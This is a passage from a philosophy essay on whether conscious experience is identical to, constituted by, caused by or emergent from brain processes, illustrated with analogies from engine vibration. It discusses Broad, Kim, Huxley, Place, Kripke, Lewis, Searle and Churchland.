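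The hum is a case of weak emergence, in which a whole has a property that none of its parts has, but the property follows from the parts and their arrangement. Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that emergence comes in a weak form, which is compatible with physicalism, and a strong form, which is not. If experience emerges in the same way as the hum, its emergence is compatible with physicalism.

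Some philosophers would not count the hum as emergent. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), Chalmers says that a weakly emergent phenomenon has to be *unexpected*, given the principles that govern the parts. He thinks "a property no part has" is too generous a definition, since filing cabinets and packs of cards would qualify. Bedau is stricter. On his definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, one can derive a weakly emergent state only by simulating the system or modelling all the interactions that lead up to it, whereas one can calculate the pitch of an engine with one line of arithmetic.

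Chalmers's example fits these definitions better. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some arrangements, known as gliders, travel across the grid. Hardly anyone would guess this from the rule, but it follows from the rule and the starting arrangement.

The dispute is partly about words, but it also reveals a weakness in the comparison. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, discusses several grades of emergence distinguished by the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. In the weakest, the whole and its parts have the same kind of feature in different amounts, as when a bronze statue has a mass of one kilogram and none of its parts has exactly that mass. In a stronger grade, the whole has a different kind of feature, as when a mouse is alive although its molecules are not.

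The pitch of the engine is like the mass of the statue, because the parts already have the same kind of property. Each cylinder has a firing rate, and the engine just has a higher one. A nerve cell, however, presumably doesn't have a small or slow pain. So the hum shows that a whole can have a new property without anyone putting it in, but it doesn't help much to explain how a whole could have a *kind* of property that its parts lack altogether. Being alive is a better model for that, as is the liquidity of water, which the philosopher John Searle uses as an example.

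### Running, shaking and sounding

When people talk about an engine's hum, they can have three different things in mind.

An engine's running consists of its pistons, valves and crankshaft going through their cycle, just as a heart's pumping consists of the activity in and around the heart.

Another is the vibration of the block, which consists of the movement of the block's own metal. The firing in the cylinders causes this vibration, because the burning gas pushes on the block as well as on the pistons. A heavier block would shake less while the pistons moved much as before. So the vibration is distinct from the firing, but it isn't something additional to what the parts of the engine are doing.

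The shaking block and the puffs of exhaust also produce sound in the air. Like the loudspeaker in the jar, an engine in an airless chamber would shake without any sound around it, as long as hoses supplied it with air and carried away the exhaust.

People draw several conclusions about experience from the comparison, and which of the three experience would have to resemble depends on the conclusion.

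- *Nobody has to add the experience to the process.* This is true of the running and the vibration. As with a stereo, it is true of the sound only where there is air.
- *The experience is distinct from the process.* For this, experience would have to be like the sound. If it is like the vibration, a pain is distinct from *some* of what goes on in the brain, such as the signals that set it off, but it is still part of what the brain does.
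- *The experience has no effect on the process.* The sound comes close to this, and the vibration, as it turns out, does not.
- *Anything with the same organisation would have the experience.* None of the three clearly supports this.

The firing order is a better model for the last conclusion. Many four-cylinder engines fire their cylinders in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. A functional copy would fire in the same order, whatever it was made of and however slowly it ran. Properties like this are *organisational*. Pitch is organisational only if speed counts as part of the pattern. Vibration is not, because it needs something with mass that can shake. Whether running qualifies depends on whether an engine has to burn fuel to count as running.

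An engine's "hum" can mean the vibration of the engine block or the sound in the air. Someone who uses the hum to argue both that nobody has to add experience and that experience is more than brain activity has probably switched from the first meaning to the second.

### Strong emergence

The idea that some wholes have properties that aren't just the sum of their parts' effects goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. In 1843 he contrasted forces, whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, with chemicals, which can combine into something unlike either. For instance, sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid make salt and water. The engine's note isn't emergent by this test, because the jolts from the four cylinders add up to produce it.

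The British philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the idea of emergence fully in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), which the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes. In Broad's sense, the characteristic properties of a whole made of parts A, B and C in some arrangement are emergent if nobody could deduce them "even in theory" from complete knowledge of A, B and C by themselves or in other wholes. The parts still determine these properties completely, so the same parts in the same arrangement always produce the same properties. A basic law connects the parts to the properties, and Broad called it trans-ordinal because it links one order of things to the next. Scientists could use the law to make predictions, but only after observing a whole of that kind. Even a being with perfect knowledge of the parts, which Broad called a mathematical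 archangel, could not work out the properties beforehand.

If the hum were strongly emergent, the archangel could calculate how every bit of metal and air would move and still not know that the engine would hum. He would have to hear an engine first and then write down a new law. This is hard to take seriously, because the law would add nothing once the air is moving in that way.

Broad thought that chemistry did contain emergent properties, and according to Kim, one of his examples was the properties of silver chloride. According to the encyclopedia, emergentism began to lose popularity shortly after Broad wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biology weakened the boundaries between the sciences. A claim that nobody could deduce one thing from another may only reflect what people can deduce at the time.

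Chalmers agrees that chemistry and biology are not strongly emergent, but he calls consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence. In *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), he defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about that level. He gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently could not deduce what it is like to see red. A world physically identical to ours but without experience also seems coherent. Many physicalists accept that the scientist could not make the deduction but deny that this makes the experience something additional to the physical processes.

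Chalmers still thinks that experience depends on the brain. On his view, a form of naturalistic dualism, a physical copy of a person in pain would also be in pain. The comparison with the hum implies the same thing, but the explanation for the copy's pain is different.

On Kim's account, to deduce a property of a whole, we first need to define the property by its causal role, as functionalists define pain. If neuroscientists then found the neural state that fills this role in human beings, we could deduce that anyone in that state is in pain, without an extra law about pain. We can deduce the hum because we can similarly define it in terms of what the engine's parts do. To hum at 100 Hz is, more or less, to move regularly back and forth 100 times a second.

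Kim doubts that a definition of this kind captures how pain feels, while functionalists think it does. The comparison with an engine does little to settle this, because someone who finds it convincing has probably already assumed that experience can be defined this way.

In Broad's account, the emergent state and its base are present at the same time. Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong, in a 2005 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead say that the base *causes* the emergent state over time. On their view, many tiny parts jointly produce something new once they have the right organisation. The parts always had the disposition to do this, but someone watching the universe before they were first organised this way would have seen no sign of it. O'Connor prefers this version because he thinks that if a basic feature reliably appears in certain circumstances, its appearance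 ought to have a causal explanation.

This version is closer to the sound in the air, where the jolt comes first and the wave follows. An earlier edition of the encyclopedia's entry notes that, for O'Connor, previous emergent states help to determine the present one. A perfect physical copy of a man with toothache, put together at noon, would have no previous experiences, so it might match his brain at noon and still not share his toothache, at least for a moment.

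### Kim's objection

Kim argues that strongly emergent states would have nothing left to cause. Suppose a woman's headache makes her want an aspirin. The headache emerges from a neural state, P, and the wish emerges from a later neural state, P*.

1. P* is enough for the wish, whatever happened before it.
2. So the headache can bring about the wish only by bringing about P*.
3. By the laws of nature, P is enough for the headache, and if the headache causes P*, the headache is enough for P*.
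4. So P is enough for P*, and we can explain P* without mentioning the headache.

The headache might be the middle link in a causal chain from P to P*, but Kim rules this out because emergence, as he and the earlier emergentists understand it, isn't causation. Alternatively, P and the headache might each be enough to cause P*, like two marksmen who hit the same target at the same moment. But then the same coincidence would happen whenever anyone acted on a feeling, and the headache would still add nothing to what P does. Kim thinks this is fatal, because the whole appeal of emergence was that minds would make a difference of their own, and that people were supposed to have built bridges and sent spacecraft to Jupiter because of what they thought and wanted.

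O'Connor can answer that P comes before the headache and causes it, so the chain is available after all. I think this is the right answer for a believer in strong emergence, but it requires them to accept a lot.

The headache must then change what happens in the brain, so a neuroscientist who tracked every molecule and applied only the known laws of physics should sometimes wrongly predict what the neurons do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this would not contradict physics, because the basic equations take forces as inputs and do not specify which forces exist. It does take the lack of evidence seriously, quoting Brian McLaughlin's verdict that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such new powers. Nobody has tracked a living brain in nearly enough detail to check for these effects, but they have not been found anywhere else either.

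Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in emergent states that act on the level below. He thinks that if any exist, quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find them, because on some interpretations a measurement makes a physical system jump in a way that its usual equation doesn't describe. On a few of those interpretations, consciousness causes the jump, but he leaves the matter open.

### A vibration that acts on the engine

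Kim's objection is not a problem for the vibration of an engine block. He holds that when a physical state fills the role that defines a property, that occurrence of the property has all the causal powers of the physical state, and there is little reason to treat them as two events. The vibration is the movement of the metal, so it doesn't have to compete with that movement as a cause.

Many petrol engines make use of this sort of vibration. Sometimes the last of the fuel and air in a cylinder explodes before the flame reaches it, and the block vibrates at several thousand cycles a second. Drivers call this knocking, and severe knocking can wreck a piston. A knock sensor on the block usually contains a crystal that produces a voltage when the vibration squeezes it. The engine's control unit responds by delaying the spark slightly until the knocking stops.

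The electronics filter out the 100 Hz hum, so it doesn't adjust the ignition. The knock is also a vibration of the engine block, but it changes how the engine runs. If a pain is related to the brain as the knock is to the engine, it can make someone wince without any new force or law.

### Huxley's steam whistle

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the English biologist T. H. Huxley suggests that the consciousness of animals is a by-product of the body's working and can no more modify that working than a locomotive's steam whistle can influence its machinery. He then says that, as far as he can judge, the same holds for people. The feeling of deciding to do something is a sign of the brain state that causes the act, but the feeling itself causes nothing. In November 1874, The Spectator singled out the whistle comparison as his clearest statement of the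 doctrine and pointed out that he had extended the doctrine to human beings.

The view that physical events cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects is now called *epiphenomenalism*. It is a form of strong emergence, since it adds a new quality to the world but no new behaviour. It also avoids the problem about evidence, because an epiphenomenalist doesn't expect neurons to do anything physics can't explain. Kim's objection therefore tends to push believers in strong emergence towards Huxley's view.

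Huxley's evidence came from animals and people that did complicated things while apparently unconscious. A frog that has lost the front of its brain croaks whenever someone strokes a certain part of its back. The French doctor Mesnet had a patient, a former sergeant, who noticed very little during abnormal spells. During one spell he wrote a letter while someone repeatedly removed the top sheet of paper. Each time he continued on the sheet below, so the last page was blank except for his signature. He then went through the motions of reading the letter over, and wrote corrections on the blank page where the words would have been.

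Huxley admits that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. But even if he was, the case doesn't show that consciousness has no effect in the rest of us. A car can roll downhill with its engine off, but that doesn't mean the engine does nothing on the flat. The sergeant also did some things badly. He drank a tumbler of strong vinegar and water without a grimace, and he didn't see or smell the tobacco pouch he had been looking for, even when it was under his nose. These failures may not have been due to a lack of consciousness, but they don't suggest that he managed just as well without it.

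The whistle has effects too. It uses steam that could have pushed the pistons, so a long blast lowers the locomotive's pressure a little. The hum of a car engine also carries off some energy. If experiences have no physical effects, they are unlike any sound that an engine makes. Huxley also says that the brain gives rise to sensation as an iron rod gives rise to heat when someone hammers it. That comparison counts against his view, because the rod's heat is the motion of its particles, and it can burn a hand.

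### Explaining what people say about their pains

Anyone who thinks that experience is something beyond the brain process has to say whether it has effects, and both answers cause difficulties.

If pain has no effects, a man's toothache is not the reason he says that his tooth hurts. His brain would have produced the same words without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this result as seemingly paradoxical, since experiences would play no part in explaining why people believe they have them. An epiphenomenalist can reply that one brain process causes both the pain and the words, so the words are still a reliable sign of the pain, just as a falling barometer is of a storm it doesn't cause. This reply is consistent, but people trust barometers because they have seen the storms arrive and said so, and on this view nothing anyone has ever said about pain was caused by a pain.

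If experience has effects, its absence ought to make a difference somewhere. If a computer simulated a man with toothache and the simulation contained no pain, we would expect it to behave differently from the real man sooner or later, perhaps by failing to complain. So if the simulated man keeps complaining exactly as the real one does, it can seem that either the simulation contains pain or pain has no effects.

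That conclusion doesn't follow. A laptop's transistors help produce its answers, and it would stop working without them. Yet an engineer could in principle build a machine from relays or water valves that ran the same programs and gave the same answers, only much more slowly. The relays or valves would do the transistors' job. In the same way, pain could play a causal role in a brain even if a simulation without pain behaved identically.

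Engineers can simulate an engine, including its knocking and its knock sensor. One number represents the shaking of the block, and the program uses it to change another number that represents the timing of the spark. The simulated engine stops knocking when the real one would. No metal shakes in the simulation, but nobody would infer from this that the shaking does nothing in a real engine.

The simulation does need to contain something that stands in for the experience. If experiences affect neurons in ways that known physics doesn't predict, as O'Connor and Wong's view allows, a simulation that used only known physics would be inaccurate, and the difference might be noticeable. A programmer who instead matched the simulation to what neurons actually do would capture the effects of experience without having to know that experience caused them.

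The transistor reply also makes it harder to tell whether a simulation is in pain. If the stand-in, rather than a pain, makes the simulated man complain, his complaints are no evidence of pain. With other people we have more evidence than what they say, because their brains are of the same kind as ours.

A functionalist will probably object to the choice of example. Whether something is a transistor depends partly on its materials and how it works, so a machine built from relays has no transistors. But it does have switches, since a switch is anything that opens and closes a circuit. If "pain" is a word like "switch", then whatever plays the role of pain in the simulated man is a pain, and his complaint is justified. One could still doubt whether a number in a program plays that role or only represents it.

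## Whether a mental state is the process itself

The shaking of an engine block is the movement of its metal, so no law of nature has to connect the two. According to the identity theory, a pain is related to a brain process in the same way. If that is right, the process that neuroscientists call the mechanism of pain may be the pain itself, and the first premise of the argument for distinguishing them is false.

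### Tables, clouds and lightning

The theory's modern form goes back to 1956, when the British philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place asked in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* whether anyone who believes in inner experiences has to be a dualist. Behaviourists of the time analysed mental states as behaviour or tendencies to behave. Place thought this worked for knowing, believing and wanting, but probably not for pains, mental images or the way things look. He took those to be processes inside the person and argued that they could still be brain processes.

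Place's argument depends on two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. "His table is an old packing case" is true because of what the table happens to be, and someone has to look at it to find out. Place called this second use the "is" of composition. We can say without contradiction that a man has a table but no packing case, but it would be a mistake to conclude that his table can't be a packing case. Place suspected philosophers of making the same mistake about pain. We can also say without contradiction that a man has a pain but nothing is going on in his brain. This shows that "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, but it leaves open whether pain is a brain process.

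Clouds are a closer parallel than tables, because every cloud consists of droplets or other particles, whereas few tables are packing cases. But you can discover what a cloud consists of by flying into it, while you can't discover nerve impulses crossing synapses by attending to a toothache. Place therefore preferred the example of lightning. You can't see electric charges by staring at a flash, so physicists had to find out by other means that lightning is a motion of charges through the air.

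Place argues that a flash of lightning is the motion of electric charges, and not a separate thing that always accompanies it, because the moving charges directly explain what an observer sees when they send light to her eyes. Constant association alone would not show this. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, but a record of one is not a record of the other. The moon explains the tide but has no such direct link to the harbour master's measurement. To show that experiences are brain processes, then, scientists would need to explain what people report about their experiences by what happened in their brains.

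This test seems too easy to pass. Huxley thought feelings were by-products of the brain, so he would have expected brain processes to explain everything people say about their feelings. If neuroscientists found such an explanation, it would match his prediction.

Place was more persuasive about a different obstacle. If you stare at a red patch and then look at a white wall, you will see a green patch. Neither the wall nor anything in your brain turns green, so it can seem that there must be a green thing somewhere outside the physical world. Place called this the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of thinking that people who describe how things look are describing objects on an inner screen. On his account, we first learn to describe the things around us and then describe our experiences by comparison. Someone who reports a green after-image is saying that she is having the sort of experience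 she normally has when she looks at a patch of green light, and that experience need not itself be green.

J. J. C. Smart, Place's former colleague in Adelaide, developed this idea in 1959. Suppose a woman reports an orange after-image. According to Smart, she means roughly that something is going on in her that is like what goes on when she is awake, has her eyes open and is looking at an orange in good light. She doesn't specify what is going on, so she can talk about her experience without knowing anything about brains, and neuroscientists can find out what it is. Critics reply that she also knows the two occasions are alike in how they feel, which is what had to be explained.

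Smart conceded that no experiment could decide between his theory that experiences are brain processes and the view that they are by-products of brain processes. He chose his theory because it was simpler. He compared the alternative to the theory that the world began in 4004 BC with the fossils already in the rocks.

Bechtel, in *Mechanism and Phenomenal Experience*, thinks identity claims can have better support than this. In his view, scientists usually adopt them early, as guesses that guide research. At the start of the twentieth century, cell biologists knew of paired chromosomes in the nucleus, and students of Mendel's work inferred that paired factors controlled heredity. Boveri and Sutton linked the two when biologists had noticed only three similarities. If the factors are parts of chromosomes, facts about one should carry over to the other, so biologists used three more known features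 of chromosomes to predict features of the factors, and two known features of the factors to predict features of chromosomes. They kept finding matches, which Bechtel argues a mere correlation would have given no reason to expect.

He hopes that experience and the brain will match up in the same way. Paul Churchland, for instance, used what is known about colour processing to devise demonstrations in which people see colours outside the range thought possible. This is a good reason to reject a brute correlation, but a weaker reason to reject naturalistic dualism, because someone who believes in systematic laws connecting brains with experiences may also expect the details to match.

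### Kripke on heat and pain

If a pain is a brain process, there is no question of how the process produces the pain, because nothing causes itself. As Myin and Zahnoun (2018) point out in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, Clark Kent doesn't cause Superman. We would still need to explain why the pain and the process seemed to be two things, just as we would with Clark Kent and Superman.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, that the usual kind of answer can't be given for pain. Philosophers' standard example of the brain process was the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, but the argument doesn't depend on whether that is the right process.

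1. If pain is C-fibre firing, neither could exist without the other, since nothing can exist without itself.
2. It seems that they could come apart. We can apparently imagine pain without the firing, or the firing without pain.
3. It also seems that heat could exist without moving molecules, although heat is the motion of molecules. But we can explain this mistake. What we are really imagining is something else that gives people the *feeling* of heat.
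4. We can't explain the case of pain like that, because anything that feels like pain is pain. To imagine the feeling without the firing is to imagine pain without the firing.
5. So, unless someone finds another explanation, we should accept that they could come apart, and that pain is not C-fibre firing.

Kripke also made the point by imagining what God would have to do to create heat and pain. God would only have to set molecules moving to create heat, though he would have to do more to make creatures feel it. But after making C-fibres fire, he would apparently still have to make creatures feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle or nothing at all.

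Line 1 is consistent with Place's claim that we have to investigate whether experiences are brain processes. Astronomers had to discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, but since both are Venus, one could never have existed without the other. Place went too far, though, if he meant that experiences are brain processes but might not have been.

Most physicalists who answer Kripke look for a different explanation of why pain and the firing seem separable. According to Brian Loar, David Papineau and others, we have two kinds of concept for one state. A neuroscientist thinks of it as the firing of certain cells. Someone who has felt pain can also think of it as *this* feeling, by remembering or imagining it, and people normally need to have had the experience to have this concept. Neither concept contains the other, so a person can imagine "this feeling, without any cells firing" without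 contradicting herself, even if both concepts refer to the same state and what she imagines is impossible.

According to this reply, whatever feels like pain is pain, but a mistaken sense of possibility doesn't always come from confusing a thing with its effects on us. On the same view, when the colour-blind scientist sees red, she gains a new way to think about a brain state she already knew under another description.

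Chalmers has responded with a dilemma about imagined beings who are physically just like us but have no experience. If they lack these special concepts, the physical facts don't explain why we have them. If they have the concepts too, the concepts don't explain what we know about our experiences, because those beings have no experiences to know about. A physicalist will probably answer that such beings are impossible, and that we can seem to imagine them because we have two kinds of concept. That answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who isn't already a physicalist. The appeal to two concepts protects the identity theory from Kripke's argument but gives no independent reason to believe the theory.

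Myin and Zahnoun offer a related diagnosis of why every scientific description of pain seems to leave something out. They think this feeling comes from trying to live through an experience and study it from outside at the same time, which is as impossible as seeing a drawing of a wire cube facing both ways at once. They also deny that the process is confined to the brain. On their view, feeling a sponge's softness is an activity of squeezing it, which involves the hand and the sponge as well as nerve cells. If they are right, copying a brain alone would not be enough to copy an experience. Their view raises the same question about boundaries as the blood did for the heart. Dreams are hard to explain on this view, since a person can dream of squeezing a sponge with nothing in their hand, though Myin and Zahnoun do count past dealings with the world as well as present ones.

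### A man, a Martian and a madman

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam raised a different objection to the identity theory. An octopus can presumably be in pain, although its nervous system is built very differently from ours. If pain is a process that occurs only in brains like ours, an octopus can't be in pain. Putnam and others turned instead to functionalism, which defines pain by its causal role, since an octopus could have a state with that role.

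David Lewis agreed that the role defines pain but thought that this supported the identity theory.

1. Pain is the state that fills the pain role.
2. In human beings, a neural process, N, fills that role.
3. So in human beings, pain is N.

Smart had asked people to accept the identity because it was simple. On Lewis's account, the identity follows from the definition and the discovery, so accepting it requires no appeal to simplicity. In the same way, a detective who knows that the murderer is whoever had the key, and that the butler had it, can conclude that the butler is the murderer.

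In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis imagines a Martian whose mind works by hydraulics. If you pinch his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, and no nerve cells fire. The filling of the cavities makes him groan, writhe and try to stop you. Lewis says the Martian is in pain, and that pain in Martians is the inflation of those cavities. "Pain" can refer to different states in different creatures, as "the winning number" can be 17 in one lottery and 9 in another.

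On the rival version, usually called role functionalism, pain is the property of having some state that fills the role. This is more like holding a winning ticket, which people in both lotteries can do even if the winning numbers differ. The man's neural process and the Martian's inflated cavities both realise pain, but neither is identical to it.

| | Lewis: pain is what fills the role | Role functionalism: pain is having something that fills it |
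|---|---|---|
| A man with N | N is his pain | N realises his pain |
| A Martian with inflated cavities | The inflation is his pain | The inflation realises his pain |
| Is the mechanism the pain? | Yes | No |
| Is having the mechanism enough for being in pain? | Yes, in a creature of that kind | Yes, if it fills the role in that creature |
| What the man and the Martian share | Each is in a state that fills the role for his kind | Pain |

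Role functionalism illustrates how the argument against identifying a mental state with its mechanism can go wrong in its last step. On this view, the brain process is not pain, but anyone whose brain process fills the role of pain is in pain, because being in pain is just having something that fills that role.

Lewis also describes a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis counts him as being in pain because he is in the state that fills the role in human beings generally, even though it doesn't fill it in him. A role functionalist who looks only at the man himself has to deny that he is in pain. She would also deny that a few C-fibres firing in a dish amount to pain, since they cause no wincing or complaints. On her view, the process is enough for pain only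 if it includes the firing's usual connections with the rest of the system.

The usual objection to Lewis is that the man and the Martian might hurt in exactly the same way, so pain should be something they share. Lewis agrees that each is in a state that fills the role for his kind, but he denies that "pain" names this shared property. What "pain" names affects whether pain causes anything, so the dispute is not only about a word. Lewis has the advantage here, because N, which he identifies with the man's pain, plainly makes the man wince.

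It is less clear that mental states cause behavior if role functionalism is true, since it identifies a mental state with the property of having some process that plays a certain role. A sleeping pill puts people to sleep because of its chemistry, and its property of containing something that puts people to sleep doesn't seem to be an additional cause. Likewise, having something that causes wincing seems a poor candidate for causing a wince. Stephen Yablo has given what is probably the best reply. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile because the tile is red, since it would have pecked at a crimson one too. Similarly, if any process with the right role would have made someone wince, the more general property may better explain why they did.

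Both versions depend on defining pain by its role. Someone persuaded by Kripke will object that a state could fill that role without hurting, and that if it didn't hurt it wouldn't be pain. Lewis replies that pain is a feeling, so a theory of which state is pain is already a theory of what it is like to be in that state. He must therefore say that his opponent only seems to be able to imagine a state that fills the role without hurting, which leaves Kripke's objection unresolved.

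### The statue and the clay

Some physicalists think that the identity theory is too strong and that functionalism leaves too much open about what a pain is. They hold that a particular pain consists entirely of neural events but is not identical to them. The standard analogy is a statue and the clay it is made of.

Suppose a sculptor models a lump of clay into a horse and then squashes it. The clay still exists afterwards, but the statue doesn't. If the statue were the clay, a single thing would have both survived the squashing and not survived it. Many metaphysicians conclude that before the squashing, the statue and the clay were two things in the same place, made of all the same particles.

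One reply is that the clay was a statue for a day, as a person may be president for four years. When her term ends, we say the country no longer has that president, but the person still exists. On this view, "the statue is gone" means only that the clay is no longer horse-shaped.

Allan Gibbard devised a case in 1975 that avoids this question. A sculptor makes the top and bottom halves of a clay figure separately and then sticks them together, so the complete statue and the complete lump begin to exist at the same moment. Later the whole thing is smashed to bits, and both end together. Everything that happens to one happens to the other. Anyone who thinks they are two things has to say that they differ in what could have happened to them, since the lump could have survived a squashing and the statue could not.

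Gibbard still thought that the statue and the clay were one thing. He held that the meaning of "could have survived" depends on how we refer to the thing. W. V. Quine gave a simpler example of this kind of dependence. The painter Barbarelli was nicknamed Giorgione, "big George". It is true that Giorgione was so called because of his size and false that Barbarelli was so called because of his size, even though they were the same man, because "so called" takes part of its meaning from the name before it. Gibbard would say that when we ask whether the *clay* could survive squashing, we are asking what could happen to it as a lump, and that when we ask about the *statue*, we are asking what could happen to it as a statue. *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* relies on the same kind of account to treat constitution as identity.

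People who think the statue and the clay are two things also have to explain why the clay can survive when the statue can't, since both have the same particles in the same places. They usually answer that statues and lumps have different conditions for continuing to exist, and that nothing deeper explains this. That answer isn't very satisfying, but it is also hard to believe that how long something could last depends on what we call it.

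Derk Pereboom applies the model to mental states. He would say that a woman could still have had the very same headache if one of the nerve cells involved had been replaced beforehand by an artificial part that did the same job. But that exact collection of neural events would not have occurred, so the headache isn't identical to the collection. The headache is still nothing over and above the neural events, because they make up the whole of it. Pereboom also holds that its power to make her reach for an aspirin consists of the powers of those events, so the headache and the events aren't independent causes of what she does.

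An identity theorist can reply, as Gibbard does, that we apply different standards for what could have been different when we call something "that very headache" and when we call it "that collection of events". Pereboom's view also answers only part of Kripke's objection. It allows the headache to occur without those particular neural events, since something else could have made it up. But if those events are all there is to the headache, they could not occur without it, and Kripke's readers can just as easily imagine the events without the headache. Pereboom still needs to explain why this seems possible.

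The statue is also an imperfect model of how the right parts could be enough for a mental state. If wind and rain happened to wear a lump of clay into the same shape, many people would say it wasn't a statue, because nobody had made it to represent anything. An exact physical copy of the statue's clay could then fail to be a statue because of its history. Someone who thinks neural events constitute pain doesn't have to accept that pain also depends on history, but the comparison with a statue doesn't rule that out.

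### Searle and the microwave cookbook

John Searle tried to combine causation with a closer relation between conscious states and the brain. In *How to study consciousness scientifically* (1998), he says that conscious states "are caused by neuronal processes" and "realized in neuronal systems". By "realized" he means that they are features of the whole system, not that something fills a role. He usually compares consciousness to the liquidity of water. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), quoted in *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, he says that a brain has consciousness in the way that many molecules together have liquidity.

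One objection is that causes and effects are separate, so if the brain causes experience, dualism is true. Searle answers that a cause can act at the same time as its effect, as gravity does when a table presses on the floor. In his view, molecules vibrating in a lattice likewise cause the table to be solid. He also admits that, in a sense, the table's solidity consists in nothing but the behaviour of its molecules.

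The gravity example, like the bowling ball on the cushion, shows only that a cause need not come before its effect. Gravity and the pressure on the floor are still different things, since hanging the table from a rope would remove the pressure but not the gravity. But nobody could remove the solidity while keeping the molecules locked in their lattice. By the tests that separated the heartbeat from the pulse, the molecules' behaviour constitutes the solidity.

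Rapaport (1988), in *To Think or Not to Think*, made a similar criticism of Searle's earlier book *Minds, Brains and Science*. He argued that the relation between solidity and the lattice isn't causal in any sense and is much more like the relation between two descriptions of one event. On his view, ordinary causation takes place among the molecules. He also thought Searle had left out a level. A play has the character Hamlet, an actor such as Olivier, and Olivier's Hamlet, the character as Olivier performs him. Rapaport would likewise distinguish pain in general, the brain, and pain as a particular brain implements it.

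Paul Churchland put the objection more memorably in a 1994 review of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for the London Review of Books, known as "Betty Crocker's Theory of Consciousness". Betty Crocker is an American brand of baking products, and its microwave cookbook explains how the oven works. Microwaves make the water molecules in food vibrate so fast that there is friction, and then "the friction, in turn, creates heat". Churchland says that the explanation should have ended with the moving molecules, because their motion already *is* heat. The cookbook leaves the reader thinking that molecules produce heat by rubbing together, as cold hands do. (Physicists now tend to keep the word "heat" for energy on its way from a hotter thing to a colder one, but that doesn't affect the point.)

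The mistake about heat belongs to the cookbook. Searle doesn't make it, and in fact says that a hot gas contains nothing but molecules moving with a certain kinetic energy. Churchland's charge is that Searle treats experience as the cookbook treats heat, as a further thing that the process brings about. He thinks that Searle's examples run together two relations. If you compress a gas quickly, you cause its temperature to rise. But the temperature is not an effect of the molecules' energy. In a simple gas, the two are related by

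average kinetic energy of a molecule = (3/2) × k × T

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. The compression makes the molecules move faster, and their moving faster is the rise in temperature. Churchland says that every available example of what Searle calls "micro-to-macro" causation works like this.

That seems right about temperature, solidity and liquidity, but Searle argues that consciousness is different. When physicists identified heat with molecular motion, they set aside the way heat feels and kept the word for what causes the feeling. We could likewise use "consciousness" for the brain processes that cause our experiences, but we would still have the experiences and would no longer have a word for them. Searle says we can't separate how a conscious state appears from what it is, as we can with heat, because the appearance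 is the state itself.

This is close to Kripke's contrast between heat and pain, but Searle doesn't draw Kripke's conclusion. He says that the difference comes from how we define words and not from the facts. If so, the difference can't show that an experience is anything more than a brain process, only that we have good reason not to redefine the word for that experience. But in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he makes a claim about the facts when he says that a description of the neurons would leave out the essential features of pain, because "the first-person features are different from the third-person features".

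Churchland answers both readings of Searle's argument. If Searle means that John knows his pain by introspection but doesn't know his brain states that way, it doesn't follow that the pain and the brain states are different. John may know that aspirin is a painkiller without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid is one, although they are the same drug. If Searle means that the features themselves differ, Churchland thinks he is assuming what he set out to prove. Churchland also thinks the physics of heat omits the feeling of warmth for the same ordinary reason that it omits the effect of heat on Peru's national income. Explaining these effects requires other theories, about brains and economies respectively.

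A reader, William Dowling, defended Searle in a letter to the paper. He said that physics can tell us all about a cold glass of water on a hot day, but that his consciousness of it would still need explaining. Churchland could agree, because he expects a theory of the brain to explain it. Dowling's point counts against Churchland only if a complete theory of the brain would also leave out the experience, and neither side has shown whether it would. Churchland's objection to Searle's word "cause" is better supported than his confidence about what neuroscience will find.

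Searle's critics have often found his claims hard to reconcile. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) points out that he compares the mental to liquidity but also insists that it is "ontologically irreducible" to the physical. In *Searle on Mind and Brain*, McGinn agrees that the mind is an aspect of the brain but asks whether it is related to the brain as liquidity is to molecules. In an exchange with Searle in the New York Review of Books, Chalmers says that the claim that brains cause consciousness states the problem without solving it, because we want to know which properties of the brain cause consciousness and by what laws.

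Many readers take Searle for a property dualist, but he rejects the label in *Why I am not a property dualist* (Searle 2008). Whether he can reject it depends on what he means when he says that experiences are "caused by" brain processes. If he means it in the sense in which liquidity is caused by the behavior of molecules, then brain processes constitute experiences, and he and Pereboom have little to disagree about. If he means that the process brings about something distinct from itself, his view is hard to distinguish from naturalistic dualism.

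Searle expects consciousness to seem less mysterious once there is a good causal theory of it. We understand the heart well enough to see that if it contracts in a certain way, blood *must* flow through the arteries, and he hopes neuroscientists will eventually see why certain brain processes must bring consciousness with them. But the flow of blood is an effect of the contraction, so the example doesn't settle whether a mental state is the brain process itself or an effect of it. Searle allows that some quite different chemistry might also cause consciousness, but doubts that anyone could use it to produce consciousness on purpose before finding out how brains do it.

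## Whether experiments can tell what makes up an experience from what causes it

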